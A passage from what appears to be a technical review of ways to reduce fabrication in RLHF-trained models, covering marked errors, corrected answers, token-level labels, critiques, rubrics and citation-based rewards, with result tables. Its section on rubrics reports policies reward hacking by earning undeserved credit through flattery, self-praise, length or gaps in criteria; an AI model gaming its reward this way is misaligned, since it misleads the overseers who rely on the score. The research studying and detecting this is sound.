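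The same workers compared four answers to each question for the preference-based version. Both tasks paid $1.65 per question and took about six minutes, compared with about 15 minutes for writing a full example answer. The reward models in both versions learnt from about 2,800 questions. Few studies of marked errors control the labelling budget this closely.

| Training | Sentences with a predicted factual error |
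|---|---|
| SFT on 1,000 examples | 25.1% |
| SFT on all 3,853 examples | 24.4% |
| SFT on 1,000, then preference-based RLHF | 21.9% |
| SFT on 1,000, then RLHF with marked errors | 18.4% |

These figures favour the last policy because they come from the factual reward model that trained it. However, workers who marked errors in the answers to 200 test questions also found the fewest factual errors in that policy's answers. Their overall preferences were closer. They rated its answers better than the preference-trained policy's in 30.5% of cases, worse in 24.5%, and tied in the rest.

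Preference-based RLHF also reduced factual errors, by about half as much on the automatic measure. The workers had the passages, so they could see which claims lacked support, unlike a rater judging an answer from memory. But the preference reward model predicted their choices only 57.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The completeness model was 70.9% accurate on its narrower question. Workers also agreed with each other more when marking faults than when picking an overall winner.

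Unlike comparisons, marked errors show both where a fault is and what kind it is, and the question-answering experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two. Another experiment by Wu and colleagues isolates the effect of location, though for toxic language. The same toxicity classifier supplied the reward either once for the whole text or after each sentence, based on how much that sentence changed the score. The average worst-case toxicity score fell from 0.192 before training to 0.130 with the whole-text reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards. Because the classifier was the same, this is good evidence that the location of a reward matters by itself.

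A developer using several reward models also has to choose their weights. When Wu and colleagues left out the factual reward and kept the other two, predicted factual errors on their development questions rose from 26.5% before reinforcement learning to 36.0% after it. The policy answered without drawing on the passages. Raising the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4 made answers about a third shorter and raised predicted errors from 14.0% to 24.0%. Longer answers were more accurate here because they copied more from the passages, an advantage that a policy answering from memory would not have.

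### Correcting descriptions of images

Models that describe images are convenient for studying fabrication because some image collections come with a list of the objects in each picture. A program can then count the objects that a description mentions but the picture lacks.

In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked people to correct the wrong parts of such descriptions. They collected about 1,400 answers from the model Muffin. The answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections, and 41% of the corrections concerned objects. Each original answer and its corrected version formed a preference pair.

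Ordinary DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, with equal weight. Yu and colleagues instead used

score = (sum over unchanged tokens + 5 × sum over corrected tokens) / N

where N is the number of unchanged tokens plus five times the number of corrected ones. If 8 of 64 tokens are corrections, their share of the total weight rises from 13% to 42%.

Before this stage, the researchers also tuned the model on VQAv2, a set of questions about images, with short answers written by people. People then checked the models' answers to 146 test prompts. The table gives the percentage of answers with each kind of error.

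| Training | Objects | Positions | Numbers | Any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 | 74.7 |
| VQAv2 only | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 65.1 |
| VQAv2, then corrections with ordinary DPO | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 57.5 |
| VQAv2, then corrections with extra weight | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 | 55.5 |

The paper's headline reduction of 34.8% is for errors about objects. Errors of any kind fell by 26%, and half of that reduction came from VQAv2. But the corrections seem to account for the whole reduction in object errors.

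Extra weight on the corrected words made little difference. The two-point gap in the last column is about three answers, and ordinary DPO did better on numbers. I think the form of the pairs explains this.

The two answers are identical up to the first correction, so those tokens cancel out exactly in DPO's comparison, and most of the remaining difference comes from the corrected words. A comparison can therefore show where the error is, even without marks, if the two answers differ in little else.

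Yu and colleagues also trained on 2,200 ordinary comparisons about hallucination from another project. About 200 corrected answers reduced the hallucination rate as much as those comparisons did, so each corrected answer had a larger effect. However, the corrected answers were Muffin's own, so the two sets differed in more than the type of feedback. The result also doesn't show that corrections take less time overall, because correcting several phrases probably takes longer than choosing between two answers.

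Training had mixed effects on other abilities. On a test graded by GPT-4, the conversation score rose from 89.3 to 93.1, but detailed description fell from 79.7 to 75.3 and complex reasoning from 97.7 to 91.6.

The researchers also cited Schulman's lecture and tested his warning about imitation. They fine-tuned their model on 1,200 descriptions by GPT-4V, a stronger model that processed images at higher resolution. The share of answers with an error rose from 55.5% to 75.3%, and the share with an invented object rose from 21.9% to 45.2%. These increases fit Schulman's account, although the new descriptions also mentioned many more objects, which gave the model more chances to be wrong.

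### Showing the reward model the facts

Factually Augmented RLHF, another method from 2023, keeps ordinary comparisons but also gives the reward model a text description of the image. The reward model can then check a claim against the description instead of relying on the image. This should raise q from the earlier formula (the share of fabrications the reward model recognises), at least for objects the description covers.

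Its developers trained the reward model on 10,000 human comparisons and the policy, LLaVA-RLHF, on 72,000 further examples. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, 38.1% of LLaVA-RLHF's detailed descriptions contained an invented object, compared with 63.0% for the earlier LLaVA model and 12.2% for RLHF-V. People found some error in 72.6% of LLaVA-RLHF's answers, 80.8% of LLaVA's and 55.5% of RLHF-V's. These systems differ in their language models and earlier training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the descriptions or the corrections.

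### Comparisons that target one fault

*RLHF-V* used the pairs to train the policy directly. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) used similar pairs to train a reward model and left the policy unchanged. It combined about 40,000 pairs from four datasets, including *RLHF-V*. In each pair, the preferred answer was the one without hallucinations.

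Their loss adds two terms to the Bradley–Terry one:

(r_preferred − 1)² + (r_rejected)²

These pull the scores of preferred answers towards 1 and those of rejected answers towards 0, which gives the scale a fixed zero point that comparisons alone don't provide.

The reward model then guides the writing of each caption. The policy generates 30 candidates for the next sentence, the reward model scores the caption so far with each one added, and the program keeps the best and repeats. A second score, from an object detector, can reward captions for mentioning more of what is in the picture. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters on COCO, a standard image dataset.

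| Method | Object mentions that were invented | Captions with an invented object | Real objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary writing | 15.1% | 48.9% | 81.3% |
| Search by the policy's own probabilities | 15.7% | 55.0% | 81.6% |
| Hallucination score only | 4.5% | 18.2% | 76.0% |
| One-quarter hallucination score, three-quarters detector | 7.7% | 32.6% | 81.6% |

The second row also uses 30 candidates at a time, so extra search doesn't explain the improvement. With the mixed score, invented mentions fell by half, while captions covered as many real objects as before. When Mañas and colleagues ran the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-RLHF on the same test, 16.1% of its object mentions were invented, and its captions were a third longer than LLaVA-1.5's.

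Pairwise comparisons can thus greatly reduce fabrication if they judge only fabrication and the system applies the resulting score sentence by sentence. The budgets were far from equal, however, because guided writing needs 30 candidates for every sentence and some of the pairs contain the human corrections from *RLHF-V*. A policy trained against this reward model might also learn to make errors that the reward model misses.

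Changing the training objective, like using better pairs, can improve preference training for images. *Context Blindness in DPO* (2026) makes preferences depend more on the context supplied, and reports less object hallucination with several variants of DPO.

### Labels on single words

A developer can get word-level labels without human markers by inserting the errors deliberately. Huang, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift*, did this at the University of Southern California. They used summaries into which a model had inserted false details, with a label on every token. Their method, TOPL, works in three steps:

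1. Attach a small classifier to one of the model's later layers, in place of the part that predicts the next word.
2. Train the classifier and a small set of added weights in the layers below it to tell good tokens from bad ones.
3. Discard the classifier, keep the added weights, and let the model write as usual.

The model writes no summaries during this training, but learning to recognise false details changes its internal state in a way that also affects what it writes.

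The researchers compared TOPL with other methods, including one based on *TLDR* (Fu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), which trained a token-level reward model for image descriptions. They tested the models on 11 summarisation datasets not used in training. A separate checking model scored each sentence for support in the source document, and the table gives the averages on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Training | Qwen 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
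|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 85.1 | 85.6 | 82.2 |
| DPO | 84.7 | 85.6 | 81.2 |
| One true/false label per summary | 84.3 | 81.4 | 81.6 |
| *TLDR*, token labels | 85.3 | 85.1 | 83.3 |
| Lowering the probability of bad tokens | 83.7 | 86.6 | 83.0 |
| TOPL, token labels | 87.3 | 86.2 | 84.0 |

The third row is the most useful comparison because it uses the same summaries and the same kind of classifier, but with coarser labels. Token labels scored 2.4 to 4.8 points higher. Their advantage over DPO was smaller, at 0.6 to 2.8 points, and the other token-level methods sometimes did worse than DPO. On summaries like those used in training, Gemma did worse with TOPL than with either SFT or DPO.

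Qwen also improved over its starting point when Huang and colleagues assigned the labels at random, so information about where the errors are can't account for all of its gain. Random labels made Llama and Gemma substantially worse. The inserted errors are another limitation. Reward models detect deliberate errors more easily than natural ones, and a classifier trained on inserted errors may miss the fabrications a policy would write by itself.

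Other methods apply token-level signals during reinforcement learning. *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* has the policy check its own claims against outside sources and turns each verdict into rewards for the tokens in that claim. *Text2Grad* similarly uses written criticism, matching each comment to the words it refers to.

*BALTO* (2026) warns that penalising only the tokens marked as fabricated may lead a policy to write shorter or less informative answers, while adding a fixed reward for every true token may encourage padding. It proposes making the penalties and rewards within each answer sum to zero. For example, if an answer has 4 fabricated tokens and 16 true ones, a penalty of 1 for each fabricated token would be balanced by a reward of 0.25 for each true one. The total is zero whatever the answer's length, and only the difference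 between true and fabricated tokens affects training.

It is less clear how small the marked unit should be. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* that single tokens may be too fine, and assign rewards to short segments. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) learns to divide each sentence's reward among its tokens, without token labels. Fabrications vary in length, from a date that may occupy only a few tokens to an invented event that can take up the whole sentence.

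Whatever unit of text the feedback covers, training has to apply it to the right words. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) tested a method that gives more weight to the tokens that decide each reward, using models that write database queries and use software tools. When the researchers shuffled those weights within each answer, the improvement over ordinary training disappeared. The method made training steps 10–20% longer. The experiment didn't measure fabrication.

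Goodfire, an interpretability company, locates suspected errors and has the policy repair them. One probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal state, finds names and other specific details in an answer, and a second judges whether each is fabricated. The policy then writes several possible corrections or retractions, and two more probes score these to provide the reward. The policy can then withdraw one doubtful detail and keep the rest of the answer, but only if the first probe finds that detail and the second flags it.

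## Reward models given reasons, critiques or rubrics

Marking errors in an answer shows where it went wrong, and sometimes which of a few kinds of fault it has. A written reason can include much more, such as that a cited trial never took place. Comparisons omit such reasons, which was part of Schulman's complaint. Researchers who infer the reasons from existing pairs can't distinguish between explanations that fit the same choices, so others have supplied the reasons directly, in four main ways.

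| Design | What goes in | What comes out | What learns from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs built from principles | Question, answer, sometimes documents | A score | A reward model, from pairs whose better answer the developers know in advance |
| Written justifications | Prompt and two answers | An explanation and a winner | A reward model, from raters' explanations |
| Critiques | Prompt and one answer | A critique, then a score | A reward model, from comparisons and critiques |
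| Rubrics | Prompt, answer and a list of criteria | A verdict on each criterion, combined into a score | The policy, while a general language model applies the criteria |

Training a reward model on reasons as well as preferences might help it predict preferences it has not seen, or it might make the policy fabricate less. Most studies measure only how well the reward model predicts preferences. Better prediction does not necessarily reduce fabrication, because a reward model that predicts raters perfectly also reproduces their mistakes.

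### Pairs built from stated principles

At Microsoft Research, Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, chose the reason first and then produced pairs of answers to match it. They took questions mainly from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and used six rules, which they call axioms:

- An answer with more upvotes beats one with fewer.
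- An answer to the question beats an answer to a related question.
- A ChatGPT answer written with retrieved documents beats one written without them.
- A sound answer beats a falsified version of it.
- An answer based on relevant documents beats one based on irrelevant documents.
- A combination of the two most popular answers beats a less popular answer.

The rule about falsified answers is the most relevant to fabrication. A language model split a sound answer into claims, made each claim wrong but believable, and joined the altered claims into fluent text. The developers know which answer is false because they had it falsified, so the label does not depend on a rater noticing the errors.

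That matters, because people often didn't notice. The researchers showed 556 pairs of each kind to human annotators and to GPT-4.

| Answer shown against the falsified one | People preferred it | GPT-4 preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Most upvoted human answer | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| ChatGPT without documents | 71.9% | 89.7% |
| ChatGPT with documents | 74.5% | 93.2% |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model trained on the people's choices would score the falsified answer only 1.1 points below the ChatGPT answer written with documents, and 0.4 points below the human one. The falsified answers had many altered claims, and one invented reference in an otherwise accurate answer is probably harder to spot.

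Rosset and colleagues then dropped any type of pair where people chose the intended winner less than 70% of the time. This keeps badly made pairs out of the training data, but it also makes human judgement the final test again. The rule excluded pairs comparing ChatGPT's answers with and without documents, because people preferred the answer written with documents only 57.4% of the time.

Their reward model reads a question, an answer and optionally some documents, and outputs a score. Its loss is

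max(0, m − (r_preferred − r_rejected))

The loss is zero once the preferred answer outscores the other by the margin m. For upvoted answers, the margin depends on the ratio of votes. For most of the generated pairs it is fixed at 0.25, so a falsified answer only has to score as far below its rival as a slightly less thorough one does. The pairs show why an answer is preferred but not how serious the other's fault is. In one variant, GPT-4 scored the answers and the difference between their scores determined the margin.

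With all six rules, a reward model with only 220 million parameters agreed with the majority of annotators on 66.8% of pairs from hard research questions. GPT-4 agreed on 65.4%, and a reward model trained on upvotes alone agreed on 38.3%, worse than guessing.

The evidence about truth is weaker. The main results give accuracy on new pairs for three of the rules, but not for the one about falsified answers. Adding the falsified pairs also reduced the reward model's accuracy at preferring documented answers to undocumented ones from 69.5% to 22.8% when it could see the documents. This is probably because the falsified answers started out as documented ones, so the reward model learnt to penalize their style. Adding pairs for the remaining rules raised the figure to 79.0%. Rosset and colleagues did not train a policy, so the effect on fabrication is unknown.

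### How much better, and why

The most direct test of Schulman's complaint is Nvidia's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024). Three to five annotators per prompt rated each of two answers on a five-point scale for helpfulness, correctness and three other qualities. They then marked one answer as slightly better, better or much better than the other, and explained why.

Annotators had trouble agreeing on how strong a preference was. Their agreement was 0.49, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It rose to 0.88 after the researchers kept only the three most similar ratings for each pair and removed pairs with wide disagreement or no clear winner. This left 6,766 pairs for training.

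The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B on each kind of signal and tested them on the original RewardBench, where a reward model must pick the better of two answers in ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning.

| Training signal | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Winner only | 91.5 |
| Winner, with strength as a required margin | 91.5 |
| Winner, with strength as a multiplier | 92.7 |
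| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then winner with multiplier | 93.7 |
| Written reason, then winner | 88.1 |
| Winner only, in the same written format | 90.0 |

The multiplier m is 1 for slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better, and the loss becomes

loss = −m · log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

This doesn't necessarily widen the gap between two kinds of answer. If raters feel equally strongly whichever kind they choose, m multiplies both sides of the calculation and the best-fitting gap stays the same. The gap changes when raters feel more strongly about choosing one kind than the other.

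The lenient raters from earlier preferred an abstention to a fabrication 60% of the time. Suppose those who notice the fabrication call the abstention much better, those who miss it call the fabrication only slightly better, and the loss gives strong preferences three times the weight of slight ones. The weighted win rate is then 3 × 0.6 / (3 × 0.6 + 0.4) = 82%, and the reward gap grows from 0.41 to 1.50 points. If nothing else changes, the answering threshold rises from 16% to 41%. Preference strengths help only if the raters who miss the fabrication have weaker preferences than those who notice it. If they have the strong preferences instead, the same loss ranks the fabrication above the abstention.

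In the experiment, using preference strength as a multiplier added 1.2 points, while using it as a margin added nothing. Wang and colleagues conclude that ratings and comparisons work about equally well, as long as training uses the strength of the preference. Ratings have the further advantage of letting a developer reject answers below a fixed score, because the predicted scores usually stay between 0 and 4 and each number has a meaning. The best comparison-based model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.65.

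Training the reward model to explain its choice before naming the winner lowered its score to 88.1, from 90.0 when it learned to name only the winner in the same written format. The explanations raised its score in hard chat from 80.0 to 82.2 but lowered it in reasoning from 90.9 to 84.9. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model may learn why an answer is better more effectively on its own than from people's explanations. They also caution that their dataset is small and the explanations had no fixed form, so more structured reasons might do better.

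RewardBench has no category for factual accuracy, so these scores don't measure how the reward models treat fabrication. The model trained on all five ratings, including correctness, scored 92.4, slightly below the one trained on helpfulness alone. A correctness rating might matter more on a test of false claims.

When Wang and colleagues trained a Llama policy with their best reward model, its score on Arena Hard, a test of difficult requests, rose from 55.7 to 85.0, and its answers on another test became 27% longer. When they instead used DPO directly on the pairs, including preference strengths as a multiplier made almost no difference (52.9 with the multiplier and 52.8 without). Their main tests of the policies measure helpfulness, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo, and don't count false claims.

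### Explanations in the policy's own training

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, skipped the reward model and added explanations to DPO. The policy learns to favour the preferred answer and also to write out why it was better:

loss = DPO loss − γ · log π(explanation | prompt, both answers, which one won)

Here γ sets how much the explanation counts. Language models wrote the explanations. In the main experiments, Mistral 7B explained up to 12,000 choices from each of two public datasets and was then trained on its own explanations.

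On one dataset, DPO needed 9,000 preference pairs without explanations to beat the SFT model about 60% of the time, but only 3,000 with them. In direct comparison, a GPT-4o judge also preferred the answers of the policy trained with explanations more than 60% of the time.

Just and colleagues also measured accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched a reference answer and the average length of answers to other prompts.

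| Training data | Right, DPO | Right, with explanations | Length, DPO | Length, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | 34.9% | 35.7% | 2,021 characters | 364 characters |
| UltraFeedback | 31.5% | 33.1% | 2,066 characters | 1,299 characters |

The results don't establish the reduction in hallucination that the abstract describes. The gains are small, at 0.8 and 1.6 percentage points, and an exact-match score counts both an honest "I don't know" and a fabrication as failures. The table also omits the model's accuracy before preference training, so both methods might have lowered it. The much shorter answers may contain fewer false claims because they contain fewer claims overall. The researchers didn't count false claims, and they call for future work to measure hallucinations in the policies' answers.

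This evidence is weak, but it is the closest that any of these studies of written reasons and critiques comes to measuring fabrication in a trained policy. Very few studies measure it directly.

The content of the explanations affected the policy. When Just and colleagues shuffled them so that each one described the wrong pair, the resulting policy won less than 1% of comparisons with the original. A policy trained on explanations with reversed meanings won 10%. The policy learned faster from general explanations, which tended to mention clarity, conciseness and directness, than from detailed ones.

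But the model was given the rater's choice before it wrote the explanations. If a rater had preferred an answer with an invented reference, the model was asked to explain why that answer was better. The paper's mathematical argument has the same limit because it measures an explanation's value by how much information the explanation gives about the rater's choice. A perfect explanation of a mistaken choice therefore counts as fully informative.

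### Critiques before a score

A critique-writing reward model doesn't know who won. It looks at one answer, and the critique comes before the score.

*Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues, 2024) uses the simplest version, in which a separate language model writes a short critique of each answer's helpfulness and correctness. The researchers, most of them at the AI company Cohere, trained reward models on 5,000 human comparisons with the critiques attached to the answers. They also gave the reward models a critique of every test answer. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, weighting the four categories equally.

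| Reward model built from | No critiques | Critiques by Llama 2 7B | Critiques by GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, pretrained only | 49.7% | 47.0% | 58.0% |
| Command 35B, pretrained only | 56.5% | 57.3% | 68.0% |
| Command R 35B, already trained on preferences | 69.5% | 61.2% | 70.4% |

Good critiques considerably improved the pretrained models' accuracy. For the model that had already learnt from many comparisons, GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised accuracy by less than a point, and critiques from each of the five other critics lowered it. The benefit of critiques from Command R+, a weaker critic, also disappeared when the researchers had about 200,000 comparisons. Critiques seem to partly substitute for more preference data. Ye and colleagues did not train a policy, and they warn that the critiques may contain hallucinations.

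Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, trained the reward model to write the critique itself:

1. Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model, writes critiques of the training answers, and the reward model learns to imitate them.
2. The reward model writes its own critiques of the same answers, and these replace the larger model's.
3. The reward model learns to score each answer after reading its own critique, using the Bradley–Terry loss, and keeps practising critiques at the same time.

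When the researchers trained the reward model to score answers using the larger model's critiques instead of its own, the win rate of the answers it picked fell by 3.3 percentage points for the smaller version and 1.6 for the larger version. The reward model had learnt to rely on better critiques than it could write. This resembles Schulman's problem with example answers.

Critiques raised RewardBench accuracy by 4.65 points for the 8-billion-parameter reward model and 5.84 points for the 70-billion-parameter one. When each reward model chose the best of 16 answers, critiques raised the win rate of the chosen answers by less, 1.84 and 0.89 points. Llama 3.1 405B had also labelled the preferences and judged the wins, so this experiment measures agreement with one model's judgments at every stage.

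In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) had Llama 3.1 70B, rather than a stronger model, write ten critiques of every answer, each with a score from 1 to 10. They kept a pair only if the preferred answer had the higher average score, then had the same model summarise the critiques or pick the best two. They also retrained the earlier methods on the same pairs, which makes theirs the fairest comparison.

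| Reward model | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| No critiques | 86.4 |
| Critiques attached, as in Ye and colleagues | 87.3 |
| Critiques learnt from a stronger model, as in Ankner and colleagues | 87.6 |
| Own critiques, summarised | 89.6 |
| Own critiques, best two | 90.5 |

Critiques improve agreement with preferences by one to four points on equal data. More than half of the new method's gain came from safety questions, where the model has to recognise harmful requests. On the question-answering comparisons that Wu, Hu and colleagues collected alongside their marked errors, accuracy rose only from 58.3% to 60.4%.

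Written critiques are also slow. An ordinary reward model needs about as much computation to score an answer as it takes to write one token, while a written judgement can take hundreds of tokens. Yu and colleagues gained another half to one point by averaging the scores from 32 critiques per answer, which multiplies the computation again.

### When the critic doesn't know the fact either

Suppose an answer about the imaginary botanist mentions her Nordic Botany Medal, and the critic has no information about her. Its critique may describe the answer as informative and credible because it names a specific award. The fabrication then raises the score, and the critique makes the higher score look well reasoned.

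A reward model that writes its own critique works only from the prompt, the answer and its own weights, so the critique can't supply a fact that the model lacks. But writing the critique lets the model redo a sum, notice that two sentences contradict each other, or recall something it knows but would not have used in a quick judgement. Critiques should therefore help more with faulty reasoning than with invented facts about obscure subjects.

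The available results mostly fit this. Averaging many critiques helped mainly on reasoning questions. Yu and colleagues also tested their critics on CriticBench, which measures how well a model judges solutions and whether its critiques help another model correct them. The table compares Llama 3.1 70B with the summarising version of the reward model they built from it. The first two columns give F1 scores out of 100 for judging solutions, and the last two give the percentage of answers that were right after correction.

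| Questions | Judging, before | Judging, after | Corrected, before | Corrected, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 60.4 | 89.8 | 77.7 | 90.6 |
| Mathematics | 88.5 | 96.1 | 57.3 | 72.5 |
| Code | 84.9 | 89.4 | 76.9 | 81.9 |
| Symbolic reasoning | 86.2 | 88.4 | 88.1 | 95.8 |
| Common sense | 65.5 | 75.3 | 59.3 | 57.0 |

Common-sense questions probably depend most on knowledge of the world. The critic judged answers to them better than it did before training, but they were still its weakest category and the only one in which its critiques led to fewer right answers after correction. This is indirect evidence about factual errors, since common sense differs from knowledge of specific facts, such as who won a medal. None of the three critique studies isolates factual errors, so we don't have a direct measure of how many a critic catches without documents.

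In the experiment by Rosset and colleagues, GPT-4 rejected the falsified answers about 90% of the time, far more often than people did, so a capable model can catch many errors that raters miss. However, those errors were deliberately generated by a model, and reward models are worse at detecting natural errors. The questions also came from a popular site, and the researchers suspected that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had been trained on some of the material. Detecting an invented paper on an obscure subject would be much harder.

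The way critics are trained can add to the problem. Yu and colleagues discard pairs in which the critic disagrees with the rater. Suppose raters choose correctly between a true and a fabricated answer 75% of the time, and the critic does so 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 60% of pairs and both wrong on 5%, so 92% of the remaining labels are correct. But if the critic errs only on pairs that the raters also get wrong, both are right on 75% and both wrong on 20%, so only 79% of the remaining labels are correct. The filter then removes only pairs in which the critic identified a fabrication that the rater missed.

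Many newer reward models write a critique, then name the better answer, and earn a reward if they name the right one. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as the typical method, and Qin, Liu and colleagues note in *ReflectRM* that it neglects the quality of the analysis. A guess between two answers is right half the time, so if a model has sound reasons for 60% of pairs and guesses on the rest, it names the right answer 80% of the time, but a quarter of its rewarded critiques are unsound.

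The remedy in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* is to reward critiques for resembling human ones. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses a related measure to evaluate critics. It breaks the human feedback into a checklist and calculates

F1 = 2M / (a + h)

where M is the number of matching points, a the number of points in the critic's text and h the number on the human checklist. If a person made four points and the critic makes the same four, the score is 1. If the critic also spots an invented reference that the person missed, the score falls to 8/9, or 0.89. Resemblance to human critiques discourages empty reasoning, but it can also discourage a critic from noticing more than people do.

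### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of what a good answer should contain, written before anyone sees the policy's answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a rubric for each question, based on a reference answer. It gives every criterion a weight and one of four labels: essential (critical facts and safety checks), important, optional, or pitfall (common mistakes). During reinforcement learning, another model checks the policy's answer against each criterion. In a common version, the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets.

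A rubric for the question "Who was Marta Lindqvist?" might give 5 points for stating that she was born in 1912, 3 for describing her work on mosses and 1 for being brief.

| Answer | Points | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right year, her work, brief | 9 of 9 | 1.00 |
| The same, with an invented medal | 9 of 9 | 1.00 |
| Her work, no year, brief | 4 of 9 | 0.44 |
| Her work, wrong year, brief | 4 of 9 | 0.44 |

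The rubric lets the judge check the year, which it might not have been able to do otherwise. But a wrong year scores the same as no year, which encourages guessing unless another criterion penalizes wrong years.

The invented medal is harder to catch with a rubric, because nobody writing the rubric could have predicted it. A general criterion such as "contains no invented facts" covers it in principle, but the judge then has to recognise the invention without help from the reference answer. A criterion could also require a source for each claim, which the next section discusses.

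Some reward models write their own criteria. *RM-R1* writes a rubric for chat questions or its own solution for mathematics and code problems, then judges the answers against it. For a factual question, the facts in such a rubric come only from the reward model's training.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a 2026 survey, describes rubrics as a complement to rewards from programs that check answers. The survey cites work in which combining program checks for questions with a definite answer with rubrics for open-ended ones did better than using either alone. It also cites rubrics that penalise unsound steps in mathematics, which a reward for the final answer would miss.

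### How policies game rubrics

A policy can exploit a rubric by getting credit for criteria it hasn't met, or by meeting every criterion while writing a worse answer.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates these by training a policy on medical questions with a strong judge, which makes fewer mistakes in applying the criteria. The researchers asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to compare the trained policy's answers with the starting model's. The three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they weren't.

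The same judges reversed their verdict, so the fault lay mainly in what the rubrics left out, and a better judge would not have prevented it. The comparison measured overall quality, so it doesn't show whether the trained policy fabricated more, but a rubric can easily lack a check for invented details.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracked the same problem during training. An independent measure of quality rose and then fell, while the rubric score kept climbing and responses received undeserved credit on more and more criteria.

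The proposed remedy is to leave out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the policy can't learn a template that satisfies a fixed list. All answers to a prompt are scored with the same shortened rubric, which keeps comparisons within the group fair. This should make a known set of criteria harder to exploit, but if the full rubric has no criterion against invented facts, the shortened versions won't have one either.

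*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and excessive length among the tricks that earn undeserved credit from the judge. Its testbed gives the judge a known bias and records how the policy learns to exploit it, so researchers can check whether a detection method finds that bias.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives the policy fewer ways to exploit the reward. It checks criteria with a program where possible and sends the rest to a judge, which sees only the material needed for each criterion. A program can check a date that is on the rubric, but a claim about a medal the person never won would still go to the judge, and whether the judge catches it depends on the evidence it has.

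## Rewarding answers that cite evidence

A judge with no document to check has little way to detect an invented medal. Requiring the policy to supply the document could help in two ways. The policy can take facts from the document instead of recalling them, which should raise p, its chance of being right. Raters can check claims against the document instead of guessing, which should raise q, the share of fabrications that the reward penalizes.

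Schulman suggested in his 2023 lecture that models use sources, and he had already helped to build one that did. That model and the other early ones still learnt from comparisons, but raters could now see the sources cited in the answers.

### WebGPT

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser. The model could search with Bing, follow links, and quote passages, which it then used to write an answer. The researchers first trained it to imitate about 6,000 examples of people using the browser, then trained a reward model on about 16,000 comparisons between answers. Most questions came from ELI5, a dataset drawn from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. In the best version, the model wrote 64 answers to each question and the reward model picked one.

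Raters did not have to research the facts themselves. In the full procedure, they rated how trustworthy each source was, marked how well the sources supported each claim, and then chose the better answer, giving most weight to whether it contained unsupported information. Each comparison took about ten minutes.

The researchers then trained the reward model on the final choice alone, treating "much better" the same as "better". Training it to predict some of the other ratings as well did not significantly improve its accuracy at predicting preferences. This is weak evidence against richer labels, because the test measured agreement with the overall choice, not detection of false claims, and for most of the project raters could skip the detailed ratings in 90% of tasks.

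Reading sources helped even without the reward model. On TriviaQA, GPT-3 got 58.7% right from memory and 69.5% when given an answer from the version of WebGPT trained only to imitate people. The reward model then improved the long answers. When it chose the best of 64 answers, raters preferred that answer to a single one from the imitation-only model 68% of the time, and to answers by the people who had supplied the training examples 56% of the time. Nakano and colleagues did not count fabrications in these answers, because raters found subtle ones hard to spot. They describe the remaining errors as mostly mistakes in paraphrasing or combining sources.

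### GopherCite

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, which DeepMind built from a 280-billion-parameter model. GopherCite supports each answer with one passage from a web page found through Google. While the model is quoting, the software restricts it to text from the retrieved page, so it can't invent a quotation.

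Raters compared two answers at a time, judging whether each was a plausible reply and whether its quotation supported it, then chose between them. The reward model learnt from about 33,000 rated pairs to predict both the choice and whether an answer was supported and plausible. The raters and the model were given the quotation but not the rest of the page. The table gives the percentage of answers that raters found both supported and plausible.

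| Method | Short factual questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, one answer | 50.4 | 36.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9 | 46.3 |
| Imitation, best of 64 | 80.0 | 57.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (short) or 16 (ELI5) | 74.8 | 66.9 |

Reference answers with evidence chosen by people scored 83.5% on the short questions. Each test had only about 120 questions, so gaps of a few points may be due to chance.

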